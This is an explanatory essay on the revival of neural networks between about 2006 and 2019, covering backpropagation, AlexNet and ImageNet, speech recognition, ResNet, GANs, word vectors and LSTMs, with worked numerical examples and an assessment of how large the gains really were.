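# The 2010s revival of neural networks, and why progress then looked faster than it does in retrospect

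## What are neural networks, and why were they out of favour before 2010?

A neural network is a computer program made of layers of simple numerical units, and it learns from data how strongly to connect them. Deep learning is the training of neural networks with many layers. Most of the field of artificial intelligence (AI) had given up on neural networks before 2010, but between about 2009 and 2019 deep learning went from a minority interest to the field's main method, first in speech and image recognition and later in translation and game playing. Many researchers felt at the time that the field was accelerating towards general intelligence, meaning machines that can handle about the same range of tasks as people. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's research division and had an insider's enthusiasm, reported in *A Golden Decade of Deep Learning* (2022) that researchers posted more than 32 times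 as many machine-learning papers to a popular preprint server in 2018 as in 2009. Later work found that some of the decade's gains were smaller than they had appeared and that contemporaries had underrated others.

### How a network computes and learns

A unit takes numbers as input, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. The usual choice since the early 2010s is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Older networks mostly used S-shaped curves such as the logistic function, which squeezes any sum to between 0 and 1. Each layer takes its input from the layer before, and the layers between input and output are called hidden layers. Without the non-linear function, a stack of layers could be replaced by a single layer of weighted sums.

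Training begins with random weights. The network processes an example, and a loss function expresses the gap between its output and the correct answer as a single number. Gradient descent then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. To do this, it needs the gradient, which is how much the loss would change if each weight increased slightly. This is hard to work out for a weight deep inside the network, because it affects the output only through everything that comes after it. Backpropagation calculates the gradient with the chain rule of calculus, working backwards from the error at the output and multiplying together the effect of each step on the next.

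A network with two inputs, two hidden ReLU units (A and B) and one output is enough to show this. In this example, the inputs are 1 and 2, and the correct answer is 0.5.

- Unit A: 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.0
- Unit B: −0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 2 = 0.8
- Output: 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.0

With half the squared error as the loss, the loss is ½ × (1.0 − 0.5)² = 0.125. The gradient for the weight of 0.25 that joins the second input to unit A is the product of four rates. The loss changes with the output at a rate of 0.5, which is the error. The output changes with A at a rate of 0.6, the weight between them. A changes with its sum at a rate of 1, the slope of the ReLU when the sum is positive. That sum changes with the weight at a rate of 2, the value of the input. The gradient is therefore 0.5 × 0.6 × 1 × 2 = 0.6. With a learning rate (the step size) of 0.1, the new weight is 0.25 − 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.19.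 For the same inputs, the output is then 0.928 and the loss about 0.092.

In practice, each training step updates all the weights at once, using the average gradient over a small batch of examples. Training repeats this step many thousands of times. The learning rate is a hyperparameter, a setting that is not learned during training. Researchers have to search for good values, and this search, called hyperparameter tuning, can take up much of the work.

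Even a small picture of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs, and connecting each of them to 784 hidden units would take 614,656 weights. A convolutional network instead slides a small filter, perhaps 5 by 5 pixels, across the picture and uses the same 25 weights to compute a weighted sum at every position. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), in a review for *Nature*, gave two reasons why this suits images: neighbouring pixels tend to form distinctive local patterns, and a pattern that appears in one part of a picture could appear anywhere. In practice, each layer has many filters, and later layers combine the patterns that earlier ones detect.

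### How researchers score a network

A network with enough weights can memorise its training examples and still fail on new ones, which is called overfitting. Researchers therefore train on one set of examples, the training set, and measure errors on another, the test set. A benchmark is a fixed task and data set on which many groups score their systems. The state of the art is the best published score at a given date, and a baseline is an older or simpler method that a new one is expected to beat.

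For years, the standard benchmark for neural networks was MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Timothy B. Lee recounts in Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* that the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li built another dataset, Caltech 101, for her doctoral work. It had 9,000 images in 101 categories, and it became a benchmark for computer vision as other groups began training on it and comparing scores.

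Achieving a score also takes computation, which researchers measure as training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a system. In a network without convolution, backpropagation takes roughly six operations per weight per example. For a network of 1.7 million weights, one pass through the MNIST training set takes about 600 billion operations, and training usually takes many passes.

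### From the perceptron to the cheque reader

Neural networks are nearly as old as AI. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed the Mark I Perceptron, a military-funded machine that learned to recognise simple images. Its 400-pixel camera fed 512 adjustable weights and eight outputs, according to the historian Thomas Haigh's *Between the Booms* in Communications of the ACM. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed how little a perceptron with one layer of weights could recognise. It can only split its inputs with a flat boundary, so it cannot compute even "one or the other, but not both". Adding hidden layers removes that limit, but there was then no accepted way to train them. Haigh found that neural networks had disappeared from AI textbooks by the 1980s.

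Backpropagation was the missing method. Several groups discovered it independently in the 1970s and 1980s, and a 1986 paper in *Nature* by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it widely known. Its first prominent success was in reading digits. At Bell Labs, Yann LeCun and colleagues trained convolutional networks on data from the US Postal Service, which wanted to automate ZIP code reading. In 1996 the manufacturer NCR put the lab's technology into its cheque-reading machines. According to the journalist Cade Metz, whom Lee quotes, LeCun's system at one point read more than 10 percent of all cheques deposited in the United States.

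The networks worked on a commercial scale well before the 2010s, but when LeCun and others tried them on larger and more complex images, the results were poor.

### The retreat, and which reasons for it were sound

Researchers moved to other methods, above all the support vector machine, which separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest possible gap to the nearest examples on either side. According to the survey *Deep Learning Techniques for Music Generation* (2017), it had a solid mathematical basis. Its training problem also has a single best solution that a computer can reliably find, a guarantee that neural networks lacked.

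Fashion then strengthened the preference. Jitendra Malik, a computer-vision researcher and former sceptic, recalled in Communications of the ACM in 2017 an inside joke of the period that having "neural networks" in a paper's title lowered its chance of acceptance at NIPS, the field's own conference on neural computation. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton write in the prologue to a reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that, as late as about 2012, the leading computer-vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun and collaborators because a neural network gave no insight into how to design a vision system. But neural networks were not entirely out of favour. Haigh points out that students of the mid-1990s met them as something new and exciting, and that the standard AI textbook of 1995 gave them one chapter in 27.

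Neural networks also faced some real obstacles. Sepp Hochreiter, a student of Jürgen Schmidhuber, identified the most technical of them in 1991, and Schmidhuber's overview *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) calls it the fundamental problem of the field. Backpropagation multiplies together one factor per layer. The ReLU in the worked example contributed a factor of 1, but the slope of the logistic function never exceeds 0.25. With weights near 1, ten logistic layers shrink the gradient along any one path by a factor of about a million, so the layers nearest the input hardly learn. Large weights can instead make the gradient explode. Anyone who tried to train a deep network in the 1990s ran into this difficulty. Many researchers concluded that nobody could train a deep network from random starting weights, but Krizhevsky and colleagues say this was incorrect.

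In their view, the networks needed far more labelled data and far more computing power. The evidence supports both points well. Until the late 2000s, collections of labelled images held tens of thousands at most. Dean wrote an undergraduate thesis in 1990 in the belief that using 64 processors instead of one would let neural networks tackle more interesting problems. He later said they had needed about a million times the power of a 1990 computer. Schmidhuber gives the same factor for the increase in power from desktop computers of the early 1990s to those of 2014 that used graphics processing units (GPUs), chips designed for video games. These are round numbers from people in the field, but even if they were too high by a factor of ten, the networks of 1990 would still have had far too little computing power.

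The theoretical objection has held up worst. Critics feared that gradient descent would get stuck in poor local minima, where no small change to the weights lowers the loss even though a much better solution exists elsewhere. LeCun and colleagues reported in 2015 that large networks nearly always reach solutions of similar quality, whatever their starting weights. The fear had some basis for the networks of the time, since even Hinton still reported poor local minima in some deep networks in 2006. Malik wrote in 2017 that there was still no convincing proof of why the training method works so reliably, but by then the experimental results had led most researchers to stop waiting for one.

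A researcher who chose support vector machines in 2005 made a defensible choice, given the scores and computers available at the time. The mistake was to treat a shortage of data and computing power as a flaw in neural networks.

### The 2006 revival

A few groups kept working on neural networks, including Hinton's in Toronto, LeCun's in New York, Yoshua Bengio's in Montreal and Schmidhuber's in Lugano. "People thought I was just completely crazy," Hinton told Communications of the ACM. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research brought several of these researchers together, and in 2006 the group found a way around the vanishing gradient.

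Their method, pretraining, builds the network one layer at a time and needs no labels. In the version that Hinton and Salakhutdinov (2006) published in *Science*, each layer starts as a restricted Boltzmann machine, a two-layer network that joins pixels to feature detectors. Given an image, each detector switches on or off with a probability that depends on its weighted sum of the pixels. The machine then runs in reverse and produces a reconstruction of the image from the detectors alone. The weight between pixel *i* and detector *j* changes by

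Δw = ε (⟨v h⟩ data − ⟨v h⟩ reconstruction),

where ε is the learning rate and each bracket is the fraction of the time that the pixel and the detector are on together, first for real images and then for reconstructions. Once the detectors reconstruct well, their activities become the "pixels" for the next layer, and the process repeats. Backpropagation then fine-tunes the whole stack, from weights that already lie near a good solution.

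Hinton and Salakhutdinov tested pretraining on a very deep network, which they gave 20,000 images of curves to compress into six numbers each and then redraw. The pretrained network redrew new curves almost perfectly, while the same network without pretraining produced the average of the training images every time, however long it was trained.

The gain was much smaller on the standard benchmark. In *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets*, Hinton, Osindero and Teh (2006) applied layer-by-layer learning to a deep belief network, a pretrained stack that can generate digits as well as recognise them. The network had about 1.7 million weights and misclassified 1.25% of the MNIST test set, against 1.4% for support vector machines and 1.5% for the best ordinary backpropagation. The *Science* paper reported 1.2% for its own pretrained network and 1.6% for the backpropagation baseline. All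 these figures exclude methods with built-in knowledge of image geometry, such as convolution. The lead over support vector machines was 15 to 20 images in 10,000. A method with a true error rate of 1.4% would make about 140 mistakes on a test of that size, give or take a dozen depending on which digits happened to be included. The published totals therefore show only a narrow win, though an image-by-image comparison might give a firmer answer.

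Pretraining also turned out to be less necessary than it seemed. In their Turing Award lecture, *Deep Learning for AI*, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton write that ReLUs made deep networks easy to train without it, although it remained useful where labels are scarce. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton's AlexNet, which won an image-recognition contest in 2012, used no unsupervised pretraining. Schmidhuber disputes the date of the breakthrough. In *My First Deep Learning System of 1991* (2013), he describes a stack of networks that he pretrained without labels fifteen years before the 2006 papers. Those papers mattered mostly because they persuaded people to try deep networks again, just as the data and hardware were arriving.

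### Three readings of the claim

"Progress looked faster in the 2010s than it does in retrospect" can mean three things, and evidence for one may have no bearing on the others.

Progress may have looked faster than it does in retrospect because the gains were smaller than researchers reported. A new method may have beaten a baseline because researchers tuned its hyperparameters heavily and neglected the baseline's, or because the whole field had been developing methods on the same test set for years. The differences in the 2006 MNIST results are small enough that either could matter. Testing every method on new data, with equal tuning, would show how much of a reported gain was real.

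Deep learning's gains may have been real but further from general ability than they seemed. Scientific American's *Springtime for AI* credited deep learning with reviving lost ambitions in vision, speech, language and robotics. Gary Marcus, in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*, thought that it "may well be approaching a wall" and asked how far it was from general intelligence. He had voiced similar doubts in 2012, at the start of a long run of successes, so his sense of when progress would slow deserves less trust than his question about general intelligence. Even an accurate score for naming the objects in photographs doesn't answer that question.

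Alternatively, the 2010s may look slow only in comparison with the 2020s. People at the time could have been right about how large and general the gains were, and later gains could have been larger. Records from the 2010s alone are not enough to test this, because that requires a measure that covers both decades on the same scale.

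## How did neural networks win speech and image recognition by 2012?

Speech recognition was the first field in which the pretrained networks of the 2006 revival beat an established method. Speech recognisers then cut a recording into short slices, called frames, and described each with a few dozen numbers. A hidden Markov model represented speech as a chain of states, roughly the beginning, middle and end of each speech sound, with a probability for each move between states. An acoustic model scored how well each frame fitted each state, and a language model scored how plausible each sequence of words was. The recogniser then searched for the words with the best combined score.

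The usual acoustic model was a Gaussian mixture, which describes the frames belonging to each state as a weighted sum of bell-shaped curves. Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012) illustrate its weakness with points near the surface of a sphere in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*, a joint review by groups at Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM. The right kind of model can describe these points with only a few numbers, but a mixture needs a very large number of simple bell curves to cover them. The researchers expected speech to be similar, because speakers produce it by varying a fairly small number of things. The mixtures also gained little from using several neighbouring frames at once.

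The new systems kept the hidden Markov model and replaced only the mixture. A deep network took in a window of frames, often 11, and gave a probability for every state. On the tasks with large vocabularies, the number of states ranged from 761 to more than 17,000. The network's output is the probability of the state given the sound, while the hidden Markov model needs the probability of the sound given the state. By Bayes' rule,

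p(sound | state) = p(state | sound) × p(sound) / p(state).

Since p(sound) is the same for every state, the system can ignore it and just divide each output by that state's share of the training frames. Suppose the network gives silence a probability of 0.3 and silence fills 20% of the training frames, while a rare vowel state gets 0.06 and fills 0.1%. The scores are then 1.5 for silence and 60 for the vowel state, so the vowel state fits the sound better.

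In 2009 the networks began to succeed on TIMIT, a small collection of recorded sentences. Their lead was modest even in 2012, when the best deep network got 20.5% of speech sounds wrong and the best Gaussian mixture got 21.7% wrong. The gains were mostly larger on tasks with large vocabularies. The table gives word error rates, which are roughly the share of words a system gets wrong. For Bing, it gives the share of sentences instead.

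| Task | Hours of training speech | Gaussian mixture | Deep network | Relative cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard phone calls, 2003 test | 309 | 27.4% | 18.5% | 32% |
| Switchboard phone calls, 2000 test | 309 | 23.6% | 16.1% | 32% |
| Google Voice Input | 5,870 (far more for the mixture) | 16.0% | 12.3% | 23% |
| Bing voice search | 24 | 36.2% | 30.4% | 16% |
| YouTube | 1,400 | 52.3% | 47.6% | 9% |
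| English broadcast news | 50 | 18.8% | 17.5% | 7% |

The cut in errors of about a third on Switchboard was therefore the largest in a wide range of gains. Neglected baselines probably don't explain these gains, since several of the Gaussian mixtures were highly tuned systems that the companies had built themselves. On Switchboard, the network also matched a Gaussian mixture trained on 2,000 hours of speech, more than six times as much as the network had.

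The Switchboard experiments show how much depth contributed. On the 2000 test, a network with one hidden layer had an error rate of 26.0%, which was worse than the Gaussian mixture model's. Adding five frames of context on either side lowered it to 22.4%, and spreading the same 45 million weights over seven hidden layers lowered it to 17.1%. Pretraining reduced the error rate by less than one percentage point.

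### ImageNet and its contest

In the late 2000s, computer vision had no test large enough to show the advantage of a large network. The leading contest, PASCAL VOC, had 20 categories and about 20,000 images. In 2007 Fei-Fei Li started work on ImageNet, a much larger collection that she wanted to cover every kind of object people commonly encounter. She took its categories from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning and arranges the groups in a hierarchy.

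*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the team filled the categories. They sent each category's name and synonyms to several image search engines, in English and in translation. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, then saw each candidate picture with a definition and voted on whether it showed the object. The number of votes depended on the category, so five people might have to agree that a picture showed a Burmese cat, but far fewer that it showed a cat. According to Understanding AI, Li and her student Jia Deng had calculated that undergraduates would need more than 18 years to do the job, and the online workers finished it in two. By 2014 ImageNet held 14.2 million images in 21,841 categories.

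When Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 of the contest's test images by hand, they found only five wrong labels. But each image has a single label even if it shows several things, so a system can correctly name an object in it and still be marked wrong. The usual measure is therefore the top-5 error, the share of images for which the correct label is not among a system's five best guesses.

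The annual contest began in 2010 with 1,000 categories, about 1.2 million training images and 150,000 test images (100,000 in later years). Entrants submitted predictions without seeing the correct labels, which made it hard to tune a system to the test. Eleven teams entered in 2010, and the winner had a top-5 error of 28.2%. Fewer teams entered in 2011, and the winner was barely better. Both winners used support vector machines, and most vision systems of the time relied on features that researchers had designed by hand, such as the directions of edges. After these disappointing results, Li began to wonder whether ImageNet was too hard.

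### AlexNet, layer by layer

In 2011 Hinton asked Jitendra Malik, then still a sceptic, what it would take to convince him that neural networks were the future. Malik suggested PASCAL VOC, Hinton objected that it was too small, and Malik proposed ImageNet. The result is more convincing because a sceptic had picked the test beforehand. Hinton's student Alex Krizhevsky had already written fast software for training small convolutional networks on a graphics card, and another student, Ilya Sutskever, then persuaded him to try ImageNet.

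AlexNet, the network they built, takes in a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers, and passes it through eight layers of weights:

1. The first layer slides 96 filters of 11 by 11 pixels across the picture, four pixels at a time. After training, these filters respond to edges at various angles and to blobs of colour.
2. The second layer applies 256 filters of 5 by 5 to the output of the first.
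3. The third, fourth and fifth layers apply 384, 384 and 256 filters of 3 by 3.
4. The sixth and seventh layers are fully connected, with 4,096 units each, and every unit takes input from the whole layer before it.
5. The eighth layer, also fully connected, has one unit for each of the 1,000 categories. A softmax function turns their outputs into probabilities that add up to 1.

After the first, second and fifth layers, a step called max-pooling keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, so the exact position of a pattern matters less.

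The five convolutional layers hold only about 2.3 million of the 60 million weights, because each filter reuses its weights at every position. Even so, removing any of the middle layers raised the top-1 error, the share of images for which the first guess is wrong, by about two points. Nearly all the other weights are in the fully connected layers. With so many weights and only 1.2 million labelled images, overfitting was a serious danger, and several parts of the design were there to prevent it. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* gives these effects for the main parts:

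| Part | How it works | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Rectified linear units | Gradients pass through active units without shrinking | A small test network learned six times faster than with an S-shaped function |
| Two graphics cards | Each card holds half the filters, and the cards exchange data only at certain layers | Top-5 error 1.2 points lower than with half as many filters on one card |
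| Response normalisation | A unit's output shrinks when neighbouring filters respond strongly | Top-5 error 1.2 points lower |
| Overlapping pooling | Neighbourhoods in max-pooling overlap | Top-5 error 0.3 points lower |
| Data augmentation: crops and mirror images | Each training picture yields 2,048 variants | No figure, but substantial overfitting without it |
| Data augmentation: colour shifts | Training pictures vary in the colour and strength of the light | Top-1 error more than 1 point lower |
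| Dropout | Each unit in the sixth and seventh layers switches off at random half the time, so that no unit can depend on particular others | No figure, but substantial overfitting without it |
| Ten views of each test picture | The network averages its guesses over five crops and their mirror images | Top-5 error 1.3 points lower |

The four top-5 effects add up to about four points, less than half of AlexNet's lead, so a version without those refinements would probably still have won. Later designs dropped the two-card split and response normalisation, and Dive into Deep Learning's *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations* omits both as historical artefacts. Rectified linear units, dropout and data augmentation mattered more, because they made it practical to train such a large network. Training took about 90 passes through the images and five to six days on the two cards.

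### Why the winning score is given as both 15.3% and 16.4%

A single AlexNet had a top-5 error of 18.2% on the 2012 contest data. Averaging the predictions of five such networks, trained only on the contest's images, reduced this to 16.4%. For the winning entry, Krizhevsky and his co-authors added two more networks that had first trained on the whole of ImageNet, about 15 million images in 22,000 categories. Averaging all seven gave the official winning score of 15.3%. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) lists the five-network result, 16.4%, as the winner. That figure is better for comparing methods because it excludes the benefit of extra data.

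The runner-up, which averaged several classifiers built on hand-designed features, had an error of 26.2%. Even the 16.4% version was right on about 9,800 more of the 100,000 test images, whereas the lead in the 2006 digit results was 15 or 20 images. A gap of 9,800 images is too large to be luck, and because the labels were hidden, entrants had little room to tune their systems to the test.

Comparisons between years are less reliable, because the organisers replaced 321 categories in 2011 and another 90 with dog breeds in 2012. But Krizhevsky and colleagues also ran AlexNet on the 2010 test, where its error was 17.0%, compared with 28.2% for the 2010 winner and 25.7% for the best result published since. AlexNet was clearly ahead on both the 2010 and 2012 tests, though that doesn't settle whether it broke the trend of earlier years.

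Krizhevsky presented the result in Florence in October 2012. Yann LeCun stood up afterwards and called it "an unequivocal turning point in the history of computer vision".

### How much of it was new?

AlexNet was largely LeCun's design on a much larger scale. A network he described in 1998 had seven layers and 60,000 weights. AlexNet had eight layers and a thousand times as many weights, and Understanding AI finds few other differences between the two architectures.

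In 2022, Andrej Karpathy, a computer-vision researcher who had worked on the ImageNet contest, ran an experiment that helps separate the effect of better methods from that of larger scale. He rebuilt the network that LeCun and colleagues published in 1989 for reading ZIP codes. The original network had 9,760 weights and was trained on 7,291 images. Its data had apparently been lost, so Karpathy used shrunken MNIST digits. The 1989 network trained for three days on a workstation and misread 5.0% of its test digits. Karpathy's copy trained in 90 seconds on a laptop and misread 4.1%, or 82 of 2,007.

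He then added modern methods step by step. A different loss function eliminated the errors on the training set but left 87 on the test set. A newer form of gradient descent reduced the test errors to 72. Shifting the training digits by up to a pixel and training for longer cut them to 43, and dropout combined with rectified linear units cut them to 32. Modern methods alone had removed about 60% of the errors, but they needed almost four times as much training, which would have taken nearly 12 days in 1989.

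More data also helped. With about seven times as many training digits and none of the new methods, the old network misread 2.7% of the test digits. With both the extra data and the new methods, the network made 24 errors. By then Karpathy was running out of easy improvements, and he concluded that further progress would need a larger network and therefore a faster computer.

The test set is small, so the difference between 32 and 24 errors could be chance. Karpathy also seems to have judged each change by its test score, which may make the methods look slightly better than they are. The drop from 82 to 32 is too large for either problem to explain, so better ideas did reduce errors. But shifted digits and dropout, which accounted for most of the improvement, both required longer training. Better ideas alone could not have made AlexNet possible in 1989. By a rough count of operations, training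 it took about seven million times as much arithmetic as training the ZIP code network, and would have taken around 60,000 years on the 1989 workstation.

### Earlier wins on graphics cards, and who deserves the credit

Researchers had been training neural networks on graphics cards for years before AlexNet. In 2006, one group trained a convolutional network on a graphics card four times faster than on an ordinary processor. In 2009, another group trained a network with 100 million weights, more than AlexNet had, up to 70 times faster than on ordinary processors. Hinton's own group used Nvidia cards for speech recognition that same year. He recommended the cards to a conference audience, but Nvidia refused when he then asked for a free one.

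Jürgen Schmidhuber's laboratory in Lugano has the strongest rival claim. In 2011, Dan Cireşan and his colleagues there built a deep convolutional network that ran 60 times faster on graphics cards than on an ordinary processor. Their networks won four image competitions between May 2011 and September 2012, all before AlexNet's entry. The group held the MNIST record, with an error below 0.3%. Krizhevsky and his colleagues cite this work and call one of its designs "somewhat similar" to their own.

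Schmidhuber dates the breakthrough in computer vision to 2011 and thinks AlexNet has received too much of the credit. He is right that his group came first, having already won contests with deep convolutional networks on graphics cards. But AlexNet won on a test with 1,000 categories and more than a million training images, where researchers had already tried the established methods for two years. That win better explains why other researchers changed their minds. Krizhevsky and his co-authors later gave much of the credit to the pioneers of convolutional networks and called Li's dataset the essential missing ingredient.

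### How quickly the field converted

Hinton and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, who built AlexNet, later wrote that computer vision switched to deep networks within a year or two. Google paid $44 million for the company they had set up within months of the contest. In 2013 LeCun, Bengio and others founded the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which was devoted to deep learning. The topics at the two older machine-learning conferences, ICML and NeurIPS (formerly NIPS), gradually moved closer to ICLR's.

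Individual careers changed more slowly. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (Bao, Lu and Li, 2026) followed 5,359 researchers who had published at ICML or NeurIPS between 2003 and 2012. In 2012, 1,398 of them had a paper at one of these conferences. The number fell to 791 in 2013 and 588 in 2015, then rose to 841 by 2022. Part of the fall would have happened anyway, because everyone in the group had published by 2012 and many people publish at such a conference only once.

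The researchers who left were mostly junior and had few papers. Those who had stuck most closely to their earlier topics were no more likely to leave than others with similar records. Among those who stayed, the more productive researchers and long-standing teams changed direction least.

Bao and colleagues measured persistence by how similar the text of a researcher's new papers was to that of their earlier ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. After 2013, a ten-point increase in persistence was associated with about 0.28 more papers a year but a citation rank 1.8 percentile points lower. The popularity of deep-learning topics explained only about a fifth of this difference in rank. The difference is small and somewhat uncertain. Among 926 pairs of researchers matched for similar records before 2013, the more persistent ones ranked only about one point lower, which could be due to chance.

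The citation penalty for continuing to work on older machine-learning topics was also slow to appear. It was close to zero from 2013 to 2015, the three years after AlexNet, but had grown to about 2.8 percentile points for every ten points of persistence by 2022.

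## What changed in vision, image generation and language between 2013 and 2019?

Once computer vision had switched to deep networks, researchers improved on AlexNet, which had eight layers, mainly by adding more. The best entries in the 2014 ImageNet contest had about 20 layers, and the winner's top-5 error was 6.7%, less than half of AlexNet's. After that, adding more layers began to make networks worse.

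### Residual connections and very deep networks

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) showed that adding layers could make a convolutional network less accurate. Of two networks with similar designs, the one with 18 layers had a top-1 error of 27.9% on ImageNet, and the one with 34 layers had 28.5%. Overfitting could not explain this, because the deeper network also did worse on the images it had trained on.

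The result is odd because a deeper network can always copy a shallower one. Adding 16 layers that pass their input on unchanged to the trained 18-layer network would produce a 34-layer network with exactly the same error. Good weights for the deeper network existed, but gradient descent was failing to find them. Kaiming He and colleagues thought the usual explanation, vanishing gradients, was unlikely because their networks used batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's values across a batch of examples to a standard average and spread, and the gradients they measured had not vanished. Training for three times as long didn't help, and they left the cause open.

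Their remedy was the residual connection, which adds the input of a block of layers to the block's output:

y = x + F(x)

Here x is the input and F(x) is what the two or three layers in the block compute from it. If the input is 5.0 and the ideal output is 5.2, the layers only have to produce the 0.2 difference. If the block should output its input unchanged, weights near zero are enough, whereas ordinary layers would have to learn to reproduce the input exactly.

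Residual connections cut the error of the 34-layer network from 28.5% to 25.0% but hardly changed that of the 18-layer network. The connections add no weights and almost no arithmetic, so the gain must come from making the extra layers usable.

Kaiming He and colleagues then built ResNet, a residual network with up to 152 layers, which won the 2015 ImageNet contest with a top-5 error of 3.57%. As with AlexNet, the winning score came from averaging several networks, in this case six. The best single network had an error of 4.49% on a separate set of images. That network also needed less arithmetic per image than a leading 19-layer network of 2014. But adding layers did not always reduce errors. On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures, a network with 1,202 layers learned the training images almost perfectly but made more test errors than one with 110 layers (7.9% against 6.4%).

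The improvement carried over to other tasks. Putting a 101-layer ResNet into an existing system for locating objects in photographs raised the system's score on the standard test by 28%. Other researchers soon used residual connections outside vision as well, including in the Transformer, the network design behind the language models of 2018 and 2019. In the same year as ResNet, Schmidhuber's group published a similar design, the highway network, which could partly close its shortcuts.

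### Image generation as a game between two networks

A network that generates photographs has no single correct output, unlike one that labels them. The older approach was to adjust a model until it gave the training images a high probability, but for many models calculating that probability takes too much computation. In 2014 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues avoided the calculation with the generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains two networks against each other.

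The generator, G, turns a list of random numbers, z, into an image. The discriminator, D, takes an image, x, and gives the probability that it is real. *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017), an overview of the method, compares them to an art forger and an art expert. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise the following quantity and the generator to lower it:

V = average of log D(x) over real images + average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over generated images

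Suppose the discriminator gives real images a probability of 0.9 and generated ones 0.2. Then V is log 0.9 + log(1 − 0.2), or about −0.33. If the generated images become indistinguishable from real ones, the discriminator's best answer is always 0.5, and V falls to about −1.39. Training the generator doesn't require a correct output to compare against, because backpropagation through the discriminator computes how to change each of the generator's weights to make the image look more real.

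Early in training, the generated images are so poor that the discriminator rejects them with near certainty, which leaves the generator very little gradient to learn from. *Generative Adversarial Text to Image Synthesis* (2016) describes the usual fix of training the generator to raise log D(G(z)) instead of lowering log(1 − D(G(z))). For an image that the discriminator gives a 1% chance of being real, this makes the gradient 99 times as large.

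Goodfellow and colleagues proved that, in an idealised version of the game, the generated images end up with the same distribution as the real ones. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) explains that the proof assumes training can change the two functions directly, while real training can only change the weights of a network. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the standard guarantees do not cover that case. In practice, training was often unstable, and some generators produced only a few kinds of image.

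The first GANs made small pictures of digits and faces, so their main contribution was the method rather than a record score. Contemporaries were still enthusiastic, and by 2016 researchers were generating pictures from captions and Goodfellow was teaching the method at the field's main conference. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* calls the 2014 paper a breakthrough. But image generation at first had no accepted measure like the top-5 error, and people judged much of the early progress by looking at samples, so it is harder to say how large that progress was than it is for ResNet.

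### Words as vectors

Many language systems in 2013 still treated words as unrelated entries in a list, so nothing they learned about "cat" carried over to "kitten". A word vector represents a word as a few hundred numbers, and words that people use in similar ways get similar numbers. The idea dates from the 1980s, but learning good vectors took a lot of computation. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues greatly reduced that computation by removing the hidden layer from the network, in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013). Their software became known as word2vec.

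In the more successful of their two designs, called skip-gram, the network takes a word from a text and predicts the words around it. The probability of each neighbour depends on the dot product of two vectors, found by multiplying them number by number and adding the results. Turning dot products into probabilities means comparing every word in the vocabulary, perhaps a million, at every step. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013), a second paper, replaced this with negative sampling, in which the network only has to distinguish the real neighbour from between 2 and 20 words drawn at random. One computer could then process more than 100 billion words in a day.

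Arithmetic with meanings was the result that caught people's imagination. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector whose nearest word is "queen". On a test of 19,544 such analogies, the best skip-gram vectors scored 65.6%, compared with 24.6% for the best vectors previously available for download.

The new vectors were trained on 6 billion words and the old ones on 320 million, but most of the gap remained without that difference. With the same 320 million words and vectors of the same length, skip-gram correctly answered 55% of the questions about meaning and 59% of those about grammar, compared with 9% and 36% for the old vectors. A conventional neural language model came closer, with 23% and 53%. Skip-gram was a real advance, but the famous examples made it look tidier than it was, and the test was easier than it sounds.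 The researchers had written the test themselves, and their program ruled out the three words in each question as answers, so "king" could never be the answer to the example above.

Word vectors also have a basic limitation, which is that "bank" gets the same vector whether the text is about money or a river, and word order plays almost no part. They still spread quickly, and *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) described ready-made word vectors as an integral part of modern language systems.

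### The LSTM and sequence-to-sequence translation

Researchers used recurrent networks to handle whole sentences. These networks process one word at a time, combining each word with a hidden state, a list of numbers carried over from the previous step. On a 50-word sentence, backpropagation has to pass through 50 steps, so the vanishing gradient is as serious a problem as in a 50-layer network.

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber designed the long short-term memory (LSTM) in 1997 to overcome that problem. It adds a memory, c, and in its later standard form it has three gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes afresh at every step:

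- The forget gate, f, sets how much of the old memory stays.
- The input gate, i, sets how much of the new content, g, enters.
- The output gate, o, sets how much of the memory goes into the hidden state, h.

The update is

new c = f × old c + i × g, and h = o × tanh(new c),

where tanh squeezes its input to between −1 and 1. If the old memory is 2.0, the forget gate 0.9, the input gate 0.5 and the new content 0.8, the new memory is 1.8 + 0.4 = 2.2. A forget gate that stays at 0.99 preserves 61% of the memory over 50 steps, and the gradient along that path shrinks by only the same amount. When the forget gate is 1, the LSTM adds new content to an unchanged memory, much as a residual block adds a correction to its input.

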